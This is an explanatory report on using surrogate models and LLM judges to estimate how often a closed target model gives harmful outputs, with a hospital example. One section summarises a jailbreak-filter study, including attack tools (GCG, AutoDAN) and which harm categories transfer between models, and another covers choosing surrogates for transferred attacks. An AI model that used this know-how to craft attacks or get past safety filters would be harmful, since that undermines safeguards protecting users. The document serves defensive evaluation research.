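The hospital could adapt part of this method if another clinic had kept the target's drafts. Drafts are free text, so there are no curves to subtract, but physicians could label the drafts and the hospital could train a student to predict those labels from the patients' messages. As with COMPAS, the records might lack some of the target's inputs. If the target had also read each patient's medical chart, for example, collecting more records that contained only the messages would not make the student accurate.

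### A copy built from queries

An evaluator who can query the target can invent inputs if the real ones are confidential. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 imaginary patients, each described by 20 risk factors for cardiovascular disease. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate each patient's ten-year risk, ten times per patient, and fitted a linear equation to each model's replies. They could then apply the equations to the records of 357,113 real people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, without sending those records to the models. The equations were also about 900 to 2,100 times faster than the APIs.

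Han and colleagues used the Biobank data to compare the equations' predictions with what later happened to the patients. The GPT-4 equation predicted heart attacks and similar events slightly better than a standard clinical formula. This result shows that the equation predicts risk well, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would have given those patients the same estimates.

A second experiment, on kidney function, did compare the equations with the models' own estimates. GPT-4's estimates averaged 111.7, and its equation's averaged 111.0. But the models' estimates clustered around particular values, while the equations produced a smooth spread. An equation like this could get the average right and still give the wrong number of patients below a treatment threshold.

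Such copies are better for finding broad tendencies. Han and colleagues found that GPT-4's estimates of kidney function were 15.3% higher for Black patients than for otherwise identical white patients. The difference was 22.7% for Claude and 0.8% for Gemini. Doctors used to make a similar adjustment for race, but the profession has since rejected it.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how faithful such copies are and whether an auditor who can only query a model can find its faults. They used data from a large stroke trial to train eight models that predict death or disability from 25 facts about a patient. They then made 24 versions with one planted fault each. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an abrupt jump in risk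 at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age.

GPT-6 Astra, a language model, audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which were flawed. It could submit invented patients and receive predictions, but could not see inside the models. In each audit it had to write a formula that reproduced the audited model's predictions and list any problems it found.

The language model's formulas explained an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions (a mean R² of 0.976). A simpler formula that a human analyst fitted explained 95.9%. The language model's formulas were much longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42, so they would be harder for a clinician to read.

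Queries gave this audit two advantages over the COMPAS audit: the auditor knew every input the models used and could vary each one at will. These advantages probably matter more than using a language model as the auditor, since the analyst's simpler formula did almost as well.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits, or 23 of the 24 flawed models. A script by Liu and Yang found all 24, but they had designed it for exactly these three kinds of fault and given it a list of established risk factors.

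An audit can miss a fault even when the copy is accurate. The one fault the language model missed was in a logistic regression, the kind of model it copied best, with a mean R² of 0.995. It copied neural networks worst, at 0.941, but found every fault in them. The analyst's formula included only two combinations of patient characteristics, so it generally could not represent a fault that affected only patients with some other combination. Its R² was still 0.959, because R² averages over all patients and a fault in a small group has little effect on it.

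The audits also raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a check they had specified in advance. Most of these described real features of the model that were too small to pass, but 15% of all checked reports matched nothing they could find. In 21 of 24 audits of models without a planted fault, the language model listed at least one problem. An evaluator would have to check each reported problem against the target, which takes more queries.

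A faithful copy can also take many queries to build. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, studied whether systems such as toxic-comment filters work less well for some social groups. Their surrogate reliably imitated the target only after about 500 to 750 queries. They needed fewer queries when they used surrogates only to choose which comments to send to the target. They trained two surrogates that both fitted the target's answers so far, one with the largest possible performance gap between groups and one with the smallest, and then queried the target on the comments where the two disagreed most.

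For a toxicity filter, this method needed an average of 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. The reduction was smaller, from 1,748 queries to 340, when the target was GPT-4.1 mini and the task was to guess people's professions from their biographies.

### An unrelated open-weight model

The hospital would most likely use an unrelated model as its surrogate, because it can download one without the provider's help. The earlier figures from Chlenski and colleagues, a median squared correlation of 0.67 between open and closed models, make this look fairly promising, but part of that agreement exists only because both models tend to choose the right answer.

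For example, the squared correlation between GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.66 over all BoolQ questions. When Chlenski and colleagues split the questions by whether the correct answer was yes or no, it fell to 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other. The hospital wants to know when the target fails, and two models can agree on most questions because both are right, yet fail on different ones.

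Models can also give the same answer for different reasons. Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how far this shifted each model's leaning towards yes or no. The median squared correlation of these shifts between open and closed models was only 0.40. If the target relies on a different sentence of a patient's message than the surrogate, a small change in wording could make their answers differ.

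The best open-weight models also tend to be less capable than the best closed ones. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and that it was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. However, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models that CAISI tested.

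Using GLM-5.2 as a surrogate for a leading American model would therefore make the target look less dangerous at hacking and more willing to answer biology questions than it is. A single adjustment for the gap between open and closed models couldn't correct both errors.

### A prediction from many other models' results

Instead of relying on one surrogate, an evaluator can look for patterns in the results of many. CAISI uses *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model succeeds is

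1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model succeeds half the time if its ability equals the task's difficulty, and 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted this formula to the results of 35 models. It also used the approach to estimate that DeepSeek would score 32% on a set of 285 hacking challenges, after running only some of them.

This approach still needs some results from the target to estimate the target's ability. With few results, the estimate is less certain. For Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI had only one suitable benchmark, with 41 tasks, so they reported a wider margin of error than for other models. The formula also assumes that all models find the same tasks hard. If the target is excellent overall but gives unusually bad advice about blood thinners, the formula would predict too few failures on messages about warfarin.

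*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a few of the target's answers help predict the rest. The tests covered 87 combinations of models and prompt formats on six language tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. With no answers from the target, the average of ten other models' predictions matched the target's answer 60% of the time. This is not much better than guessing, because five of the six tasks had only two possible answers. Adding the target's answers to ten carefully chosen questions raised the match to 80%. These figures count right and wrong answers together, so they don't show how well the method predicts the target's mistakes.

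### Choosing a surrogate

Vivek and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which they called Nearest Source Neighbor. The evaluator runs ten candidate surrogates on the whole test set and the target on ten random questions. The evaluator then picks the candidate whose predictions on those ten questions are closest to the target's and uses it as the surrogate for the remaining questions.

On average, the surrogate chosen using ten questions agreed with the target on 79% of questions, compared with 54% for a candidate picked at random. Using the target's answers to every question to make the choice would have raised agreement only to 81%. Ten questions were therefore nearly enough to find the best available candidate, but even that candidate disagreed with the target on about one question in five. Some targets were much harder to match than others. Vivek and colleagues had no theory for deciding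 which candidates to include, and suggested only that they come from several model families.

These results come from short classification tasks and models that are now several years old. The method is still useful for the hospital if the interface is open and only the patients' messages are confidential. The hospital could invent some messages, send them to the target, and choose the open-weight model that behaves most similarly. This assumes that a model that behaves like the target on invented messages also does so on real ones.

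Ten messages would be too few, however, if the hospital wants a surrogate with the same failures as the target. If the target gives harmful advice on 10% of messages, ten random messages have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of producing no harmful reply. Every candidate that also gave ten harmless replies would then look like a perfect match. With 100 messages, the hospital could expect about ten harmful replies to compare.

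A developer can also compare models' internal workings. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose choosing surrogates by *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). The developer gives two networks the same inputs and records their activations, the numbers each network computes along the way. The developer then calculates, within each network, how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. The CKA score is close to 1 if the same pairs of inputs produce similar activations in both networks, and close to 0 if the two patterns of similarity are unrelated.

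Cox and Bunzel study attacks on image classifiers, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to a picture that fool one model and often fool others too. Because no developer can test every possible attack, Cox and Bunzel recommend designing attacks on at least three surrogates and trying them on the target. At least one surrogate should be similar to the target (a CKA score of about 0.55 or more), and at least one should be dissimilar (about 0.35 or less), because it might reveal weaknesses that a similar one would not.

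They report no experiments, so it is unclear how well this works. The method also requires the target's activations, which limits it to developers and others with access to the weights. Similar internals do not always mean similar behaviour. Chlenski and colleagues found that attention patterns, which reflect how much a model draws on each part of the text, were very similar across open language models (median squared correlation 0.90) but almost useless for predicting which sentences changed a model's answer when deleted. Attention is a different measure from CKA, but this result is a reason to test whether CKA predicts shared failures before relying on it.

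Whether to include dissimilar surrogates depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the hospital wants to estimate how often the target gives dangerous advice, a surrogate that behaves differently makes the estimate worse. For a preliminary screen, the hospital could run several different surrogates and flag every message on which any of them gave dangerous advice. This would raise more false alarms but would probably miss fewer of the target's failures.

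## How does a surrogate pre-label outputs?

An evaluator has the surrogate answer each prompt several times, has a judge label every answer, and combines those labels into one label for the prompt. A shorter method is to read a score directly from the surrogate's probabilities.

### From a prompt to a stored label

The hospital should start by fixing its pool, say 5,000 patient messages, and its definition of harm before it sees any drafts. Otherwise, it could shift the result by dropping awkward messages or loosening the definition. It could use the rule that Gu and colleagues gave their reviewers.

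The surrogate then answers each message 20 times, because the same message can lead to a safe draft on one run and a dangerous one on another. A judge labels each of the 100,000 drafts. At two minutes per draft, a physician would need more than 3,300 hours, so the judge will usually be a language model.

Let s(x) be the share of drafts for message x that the judge labels harmful. The hospital chooses a threshold τ and sets the surrogate label L_S(x) to 1 if s(x) > τ and to 0 otherwise. Suppose the patient on warfarin asks about ibuprofen, and the judge labels 4 of the 20 drafts harmful. Then s(x) = 4/20 = 0.20, and with a threshold of 0.15 the hospital flags the message. If only three drafts were harmful, the share would be exactly 0.15, and the hospital would not flag it.

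That label is uncertain. If the drafts are independent, four harmful ones out of 20 give a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 42% for the long-run share of harmful drafts. If that share is 20%, a new batch of 20 drafts has a 41% chance of containing three or fewer harmful ones, which would reverse the label.

The hospital should therefore store the count with the label, so that it can try another threshold later without generating new drafts. It should also record the versions of the surrogate and the judge, the sampling settings and the definition of harm. The interval covers only chance variation in the surrogate's drafts. It doesn't account for the possibility that the target behaves differently, and generating more drafts from the surrogate would not show whether it does.

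A threshold is useful for deciding which messages to examine first, but it can distort an estimate of risk. Suppose the share of harmful drafts is 0.20 for 500 of the 5,000 messages and zero for the rest. The hospital flags those 500 messages, or 10% of the total, but only 2% of the drafts are harmful. Risk here means how often a single reply is harmful, so the hospital should average the shares and report 2%.

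### An experiment with draft models

The figures of 20 drafts and 0.15 come from a jailbreak filter that Cai and colleagues published in May 2026. A small "draft" model answers each incoming prompt first. If too many of its drafts are unsafe, the filter refuses the prompt before it reaches the large target model.

This can work only if small models fail on the same attacks as large ones. To test this, Cai and colleagues used three automated attack tools to turn 50 harmful requests into 30,000 adversarial prompts against three large targets (Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium). Each target answered once per prompt. Six small models, with 125 million to 1 billion parameters, produced 4.23 million answers in total, and a safety classifier labelled the answers safe or unsafe.

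From these labels they calculated a transfer rate. In the notation used here,

transfer rate = (1/N) × the sum of L_T(x) × s(x) over all N prompts.

If the target's reply to a prompt was unsafe, the prompt adds the share of drafts that were also unsafe; otherwise, L_T(x) is 0 and the prompt adds nothing.

The transfer rate varied widely with the attack tool, the subject of the request and the target model. For prompts from the tool GCG, it reached 0.88 with the two smallest kinds of draft model, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M. For prompts from AutoDAN, it peaked at 0.53 and mostly stayed below 0.20. Prompts about hacking, violence, theft and misinformation often transferred at rates above 0.6, while those about fraud, illegal drugs and cyberbullying generally transferred at lower rates. Among requests about violence, those aimed at Llama-3 or Phi-3 transferred to the two draft models at rates of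 0.70 to 0.90, but those aimed at Qwen1.5 often transferred at rates below 0.20.

The transfer rate is the share of prompts on which both models fail, so a rate of 0.88 does not mean that they agree on 88% of prompts. In the invented table from the first section, both outputs were harmful on 60 of 1,000 messages, so the transfer rate would be 6%, even though the labels matched on 91.5% of messages and the surrogate also failed on 60% of the messages where the target failed.

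The transfer rate also can't exceed the target's own failure rate, so a low value may only mean that the attack rarely worked on the target. A surrogate that gave an unsafe answer to every prompt would reach the highest possible rate without helping to identify the prompts the target fails on. Cai and colleagues' formula divides by all prompts, but at one point they describe the rate as the share of successful attacks on the target that also succeed on the small model, which would be sensitivity.

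The filter can tolerate inconsistent transfer. When Cai and colleagues generated 20 drafts for each prompt, the share of unsafe drafts was nearly always zero for ordinary prompts but varied widely between zero and one for attack prompts. A low threshold on that share can therefore separate the two groups even if most drafts for an attack prompt are harmless.

They compared the filter with two existing kinds of guard. One reads only the prompt, and the other waits for the target's reply and reads both. All three used LlamaGuard 2 as the classifier, so any difference in results comes from the text it was given. They measured the defence failure rate, which is the share of attack prompts that a guard lets through.

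When OPT-125M wrote the drafts, the filter reduced this rate by an average of 32.4% compared with the prompt-only guard, and by 17.4% compared with the guard that reads the target's reply. The reductions were 29.0% and 13.9% with SmolLM-135M.

The reductions behind these averages varied widely between conditions. Compared with the prompt-only guard, the OPT-125M filter cut the failure rate by 57% for GCG attacks but by less than 8% for AutoDAN attacks, and the standard deviation across conditions was 32.9 points. Compared with the reply-reading guard, the average reduction was 17.4%, with a standard deviation of 44.7 points. Since no reduction can exceed 100%, a spread that wide around that average means the filter did worse than the guard in at least one condition.

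The speed gain was much more consistent. The filter needed 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject an attack, while the guard that waits for a full reply took up to 334 seconds. All three let through about 98% of ordinary prompts.

The threshold mattered more than the number of drafts. Raising it made the filter miss more attacks, and requiring a majority of unsafe drafts worked poorly. Drawing more drafts changed little, except under the strictest rule, which rejects a prompt if any draft is unsafe. Under that rule, the filter caught more attacks with extra drafts but also blocked more ordinary prompts. Cai and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary prompts reached 95% at a threshold of 0.20, which is hard to reconcile with 98% at the stricter threshold of 0.15.

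The main difficulty for the hospital is that the filter detects suspicious prompts, which is easier than predicting what the target will do. The defence failure rate counts every attack prompt that gets through, whether or not the target would have given a harmful reply. A filter that only recognised the odd wording of attacks would therefore score well without predicting anything about the target.

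Patients' questions about their medicines would look like the ordinary prompts in the experiment, not like attacks. The harm would come from a medical mistake in a reply intended to help, which a classifier for safety violations may not detect. The hospital would also have to treat refusals differently, because the filter takes a draft model's refusal as a sign that the prompt is harmful, while in a risk assessment a refusal is usually a harmless output. The hospital could therefore reuse the method of drawing and counting drafts, but it would need another judge, and the published accuracy would not apply.

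### Reading a score from the surrogate's probabilities

Failure scoring avoids generating and judging 20 drafts. An early version appeared in November 2023, when GPT-4 did not give users the probabilities behind its answers. Users could prompt GPT-4 for its confidence, but it output a score of 0.9 for half of all questions, so they could not rank those questions by confidence.

Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, borrowed the confidence of another model instead. They kept GPT-4's answer to each multiple-choice question but took the probability that Llama 2, an open-weight model, gave to its own answer. If Llama 2 was unsure, they treated GPT-4's answer as doubtful, even when the two models had chosen different answers. They also tried a mixture,

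confidence = (1 − α) × GPT-4's stated confidence + α × Llama 2's probability,

with α between 0 and 1. Even α = 0.001 gave most of the benefit, because it broke the ties among the many answers with the same stated confidence.

Across 12 sets of questions, asking GPT-4 for its confidence scored 80.5% on average, using Llama 2's probabilities scored 82.1%, and the mixture scored 83.4%. The best method also asked GPT-4 each question several times and scored 84.6%. Shrivastava and colleagues call these scores AUC, but they differ from the AUC defined in the first section. They are calculated by sorting the answers by confidence, finding the accuracy among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, and averaging the results. Random confidence scores would achieve 73.5%, because GPT-4 answered 73.5% of the questions correctly.

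The paper also reports the AUC in the sense used here, where 0.5 is chance. Asking GPT-4 scored 0.650, the best combined method scored 0.741, and Llama 2's probabilities alone scored 0.657. An evaluator who cannot query the target can use only Llama 2's probabilities, so the relevant result for the hospital is 0.657, which is much closer to chance than the headline figure suggests.

The surrogate's scores carry over to the target model because some of the same questions are hard for both. The correlation between whether GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered correctly was 0.39, but it was only 0.19 for GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter version.

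More recent methods get better results by giving the surrogate the target's output. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) study agents that write code or call other software. They show an open-weight model the agent's proposed action and ask whether it is correct. They then compare the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no", rather than relying on its reply. For 139 solutions to difficult coding problems, this score had an AUC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. Over five other sets of tasks taken together, its AUC was only 0.022 higher.

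Part of the improvement comes from using a model's probabilities instead of asking it to state its confidence. When Zhao and colleagues tried both methods with the same model, the probabilities gave an AUC 0.09 to 0.18 higher than a stated confidence from 0 to 100 on five of six data sets.

Longer tasks seem to be harder to score. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) tested several ways of turning a surrogate's probabilities into a confidence score for an agent's work, and all of them separated successes from failures poorly. One reason is that multiplying the probabilities of all the words in a long action gives a number close to zero whether or not the action is right. Averaging over the length avoids this problem, but the best way to average differed between benchmarks.

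Another approach is to train the scorer. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) reworded or rearranged each prompt in several ways and measured how much a model's answers changed. They trained a simple statistical model to predict from these changes whether the original answer was correct. Within a given data set, a predictor trained on one language model also worked well on others. But the predictor needs a new target's answers to many versions of every prompt, so it doesn't help an evaluator who can't query the target.

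### Checking decisions on text that nobody may read

Sometimes an evaluator has the target's outputs but isn't allowed to read the inputs. This happens to companies that run guardrails, which are filters that decide whether to flag a prompt as harmful or an attack. The company can see each decision, but its privacy promises may stop staff from reading the prompt to check whether the decision was right.

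*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, trains a second model to check a guardrail's decisions. Given a text x and the guardrail's decision, this model estimates the probability that the decision is correct. It learns from public data sets in which people have already labelled the texts.

Faulkner and colleagues used 13 data sets, covering jailbreaks, harmful requests, instructions hidden in documents and ordinary prompts. They held out each data set in turn for testing and trained on the others. This imitates a company whose users write differently from anything in its training data. They tested three open-weight guardrails but treated them as closed, giving the second model only the guardrails' decisions.

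A company that assumes every guardrail decision is correct will be right as often as the guardrail is, so the guardrail's accuracy is the baseline. The table gives averages over the 13 held-out data sets. The GPT-5.4 column shows results for the best of three ways of choosing the prompt's instructions and ten labelled examples.

| Guardrail | Assume every decision is correct | GPT-5.4 with ten examples | Phi-4, fine-tuned | Small network on embeddings | Small network on private fingerprints |
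|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 76% | 71% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 76% | 70% | 72% |

GPT-5.4 helped most on average, especially with the weakest guardrail, but even the best version for Qwen3Guard improved on the simple assumption for only 6 of the 13 data sets. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on the task) was less reliable. It helped with Phi-4, but a fine-tuned Llama model did slightly worse than the simple assumption for two of the three guardrails.

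The last two columns replace the text with numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 3,072, that represents the meaning of a text. Because software can sometimes reconstruct the text from its embedding, Faulkner and colleagues also tested a more private version. They removed names and other personal details from the text, kept only the sign of each number in its embedding, and flipped some of the signs at random. The result is a fingerprint of 3,072 ones and zeros.

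This privacy made the method much less effective. With the fingerprint version, accuracy rose by 3 points for one guardrail and 1 point for another, but fell by about half a point for the third. The fingerprint version caught only 14% to 29% of the guardrails' wrong decisions, whereas the GPT-5.4 versions caught 57% to 73%.

The scores were better for sorting decisions than for estimating how many were wrong. Among GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions, the 20% that Phi-4 rated most reliable were correct about 37 percentage points more often than the 20% it rated least reliable. But even the best-calibrated model's probabilities differed from actual accuracy by about 20 points on average. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that a company should use CorrectGuard to decide which decisions to accept and which to send for a closer check, not to estimate overall accuracy.

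The hospital's problem is harder because CorrectGuard judges yes-or-no decisions that the target has already made, whereas the hospital wants to assess free text and has no drafts from the target. The most accurate version of CorrectGuard would also be difficult to use, because sending patient messages to GPT-5.4 raises the same privacy problem as sending them to the target. A fine-tuned open-weight model on the hospital's own servers would avoid that problem but would be less accurate.

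### Errors that the judge adds

A judge's mistakes carry over to every method that relies on it. Random mistakes do limited damage if the hospital uses a sensible threshold. Suppose the judge wrongly labels 2% of harmless drafts harmful. If one harmful label among a message's 20 drafts were enough to flag it, 33% of messages with only harmless drafts would be flagged (1 − 0.98²⁰). With a threshold of 0.15, which requires four harmful labels, fewer than one in 1,000 would be.

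But this calculation is valid only if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge lacks the information that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, it will probably miss the danger in all 20 drafts, and more drafts won't help.

Features that have little to do with safety also sway language models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models choose the better of two answers, then swapped the order of the answers. The choice changed in 55.4% of cases. The hospital can avoid this problem by having the judge read one draft at a time.

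A surrogate can't easily avoid favouritism. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 real questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. Better answers can't explain this gap, because it compares different judges' rankings of the same answers. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

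Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent favouritism. The judges in the main experiment showed it without seeing the names, and it shrank slightly when Ansari and colleagues revealed them. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference.

Choosing another model from the same company may not help. Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, although this figure includes each model's ranking of its own answers. Awuni and colleagues excluded self-judgments and still found that judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more often than other judges did. Much of the effect seems to come from familiarity. Judges could more easily predict text from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

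Models can also become related through their training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small "student" models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, and then used those three as judges. For each student, they compared the win rate it got from its own teacher with the average of the win rates from its teacher and a rival judge. The closer the relationship between judge and teacher, the larger the excess:

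| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Average excess |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| One model trained on the other's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures come from a comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini. There was almost no favouritism between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so a close relationship doesn't always produce it. Favouritism is hard to detect because the judges recognised their own students' answers only about as well as chance, and few companies disclose which models' outputs they train on. Adjusting the judge's scores with separate data reduced a measure of one-sided errors from 17.8 to 7.3, but changing the judge's instructions didn't reduce it.

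Other studies have found weaker or uneven effects. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges from two model families with human raters and found no sign that either favored models from its own family. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed scoring criteria, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models, and that Gemma-4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their family. The bias was smaller for criteria that are easier to verify.

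Most of the large effects come from judges that compare answers, but the hospital's judge labels each draft separately. In the experiment by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Across the eight judges, the bias in scores ranged from −0.75 to +0.67, though part of this may reflect how strict each judge is in general. The hospital therefore can't tell in advance whether a related judge would be too lenient or too harsh.

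If the judge is too lenient towards the surrogate, the assessment will make the target look safer than it is. In the warfarin example, the message would pass if the judge overlooked one of the four harmful drafts. The error would also not cancel out in a later comparison with the target, because the judge would be lenient only towards the surrogate's outputs.

In the draft-model experiment, LlamaGuard 2 may have been too lenient towards Llama-3's replies because both are Llama models. Llama-3 was the only target for which the filter always beat the guard that read the target's own replies. Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the filter may instead have done better because 20 drafts contain more evidence than one reply.

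The hospital should therefore not use the same downloaded model to write the drafts and judge them, even though that would be cheapest. A judge from a model family unrelated to either the surrogate or the target is safer. Physicians should also label a random sample of the drafts to measure how often the judge is wrong, so that the hospital can correct its estimate for those errors.

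## How far can surrogate labels distort a risk estimate?

The surrogate's risk can be close to the target's or several times larger, even when the two models' labels match on 97% of prompts. The size of the error depends on how often the target fails and on which model fails when their labels differ.

### Where the error comes from

On any prompt, the target label minus the surrogate label is 1 if only the target fails, −1 if only the surrogate fails, and 0 if the labels match. Averaging these differences over the pool gives

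R_T − R_S = share of prompts where only the target fails − share where only the surrogate fails.

In the first section's invented table, these shares were 4.0% and 4.5%, so the surrogate's risk was 0.5 percentage points too high.

The two shares add up to the disagreement rate, which was 8.5% in that table. Their difference can't exceed their sum, so R_S can't differ from R_T by more than the disagreement rate. The error reaches this limit if all the disagreements are in the same direction, for instance if the surrogate is a weaker model that fails on every prompt where the target fails and on some others.

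If the disagreements go both ways, they partly cancel, as they did in that table. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives an example of a classifier that makes mistakes in both directions and still counts the right number of positive cases, 1,000. The cancellation depends on how common positive cases are, so it can disappear on data where they are more or less common.

### An example with 10,000 prompts

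Suppose the target fails on 100 of 10,000 prompts, so its risk is 1%. The surrogate labels have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. They flag 80 of the 100 failures, but also wrongly flag 3% of the other 9,900 prompts, or 297.

| | Target fails | Target does not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate label positive | 80 | 297 | 377 |
| Surrogate label negative | 20 | 9,603 | 9,623 |
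| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The surrogate's labels agree with the target's on 9,683 prompts, or 96.8%. Yet the surrogate's risk is 3.77%, nearly four times the target's, and only 80 of its 377 flags (21%) are correct.

Almost all of the error comes from false alarms. Harmless prompts outnumber failures by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them can produce more false alarms than there are real failures. Better sensitivity would make the estimate slightly worse, because catching all 100 failures would raise the number of flagged prompts from 377 to 397.

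The same labels would work much better for a riskier target. If the target failed on 1,000 prompts, the surrogate labels would flag 800 of them, along with 270 prompts on which it didn't fail. The estimated risk would be 10.7% instead of 10%, and 75% of the flags would be correct. At a risk of about 13%, the misses and false alarms would cancel out. Above that, the surrogate labels would underestimate the risk.

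Medical tests have the same problem. In *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, Brownstein and Chen (2021) calculated how often a positive antibody test would be correct in places with different infection rates. For a test with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, only 49% of positive results would be correct where 1% of people had been infected, compared with 91% where 10% had been infected.

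Pinterest faces this problem when it measures how often users see posts that break its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views go to such posts, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce about as many false positives as true ones. They therefore write their labelling instructions mainly to reduce false positives.

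### Correcting the estimate

An evaluator who knows the sensitivity and specificity can undo this error. The surrogate labels flag a share of the target's failures equal to the sensitivity, and a share of the remaining prompts equal to 1 − specificity. Therefore

R_S = sensitivity × R_T + (1 − specificity) × (1 − R_T).

Solving for R_T gives

R_T = (R_S + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

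In the example, this is (0.0377 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0077 / 0.77, or exactly 1%.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. An evaluator can instead convert the pass mark and leave the estimate unchanged, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does for imperfect judges. If the hospital accepts a target risk of up to 5%, the first formula converts that limit to a surrogate risk of 6.85%, so the hospital should compare R_S with 6.85%.

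The correction is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. The table keeps the sensitivity at 0.80 and the surrogate's risk at 3.77%.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected risk |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | −0.30% |
| 0.97 | 1.00% |
| 0.98 | 2.27% |
| 0.99 | 3.51% |

The risk in the first row is negative, which is impossible, so the evaluator can tell that something is wrong. With a specificity of 0.96, the surrogate labels would flag about 4% of prompts even if the target never failed, but they flagged only 3.77%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a result below 0 or above 1 means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed share of positives. Here, that share rules out any specificity below 0.9623, provided the labels are better than chance. If the evaluator instead assumed too high a specificity, such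 as 0.98, the estimate would be more than twice the true risk but would still look plausible.

Small validation studies can't measure specificity this precisely. Edwards and colleagues give an example from a health survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had checked the test on 221 people with HIV and only 32 without it. The test was negative for 31 of those 32, a specificity of 0.969. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true prevalence remained very uncertain.

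### When the error rates are known only within bounds

An evaluator may not know the exact error rates but may be willing to assume that they are no worse than certain limits. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show what follows. If the sensitivity is at least a and the specificity at least b, then

(R_S + b − 1) / b ≤ R_T ≤ R_S / a.

The upper limit holds because the surrogate labels flag at least a fraction a of the target's failures, so R_S is at least a × R_T. The lower limit holds because false alarms can account for only some of the flags. With a = 0.80 and b = 0.97, the example's surrogate risk of 3.77% implies a target risk between 0.8% and 4.7%. This range includes the true value of 1%, but its upper end is about six times its lower end.

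This may still be enough for a decision. If the hospital accepts a risk of up to 5%, the target passes as long as the sensitivity is at least 0.0377 / 0.05, or about 0.75. Statisticians call such a value a breakdown point, because the conclusion may fail beyond it. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of AI and rare diseases, reports one for each of its conclusions. Reporting the breakdown point lets readers judge whether the assumption is safe.

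Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use bounds on a judge's error rates to make estimates more precise. The judge is a language model that labels the target's own outputs. Humans label a small sample of these outputs, and the judge labels that sample and many more. The method then jointly estimates the target's failure rate, the judge's sensitivity and the judge's false-positive rate (1 − specificity). It chooses the values that make the observed labels most probable, with the judge's two rates restricted to certain intervals.

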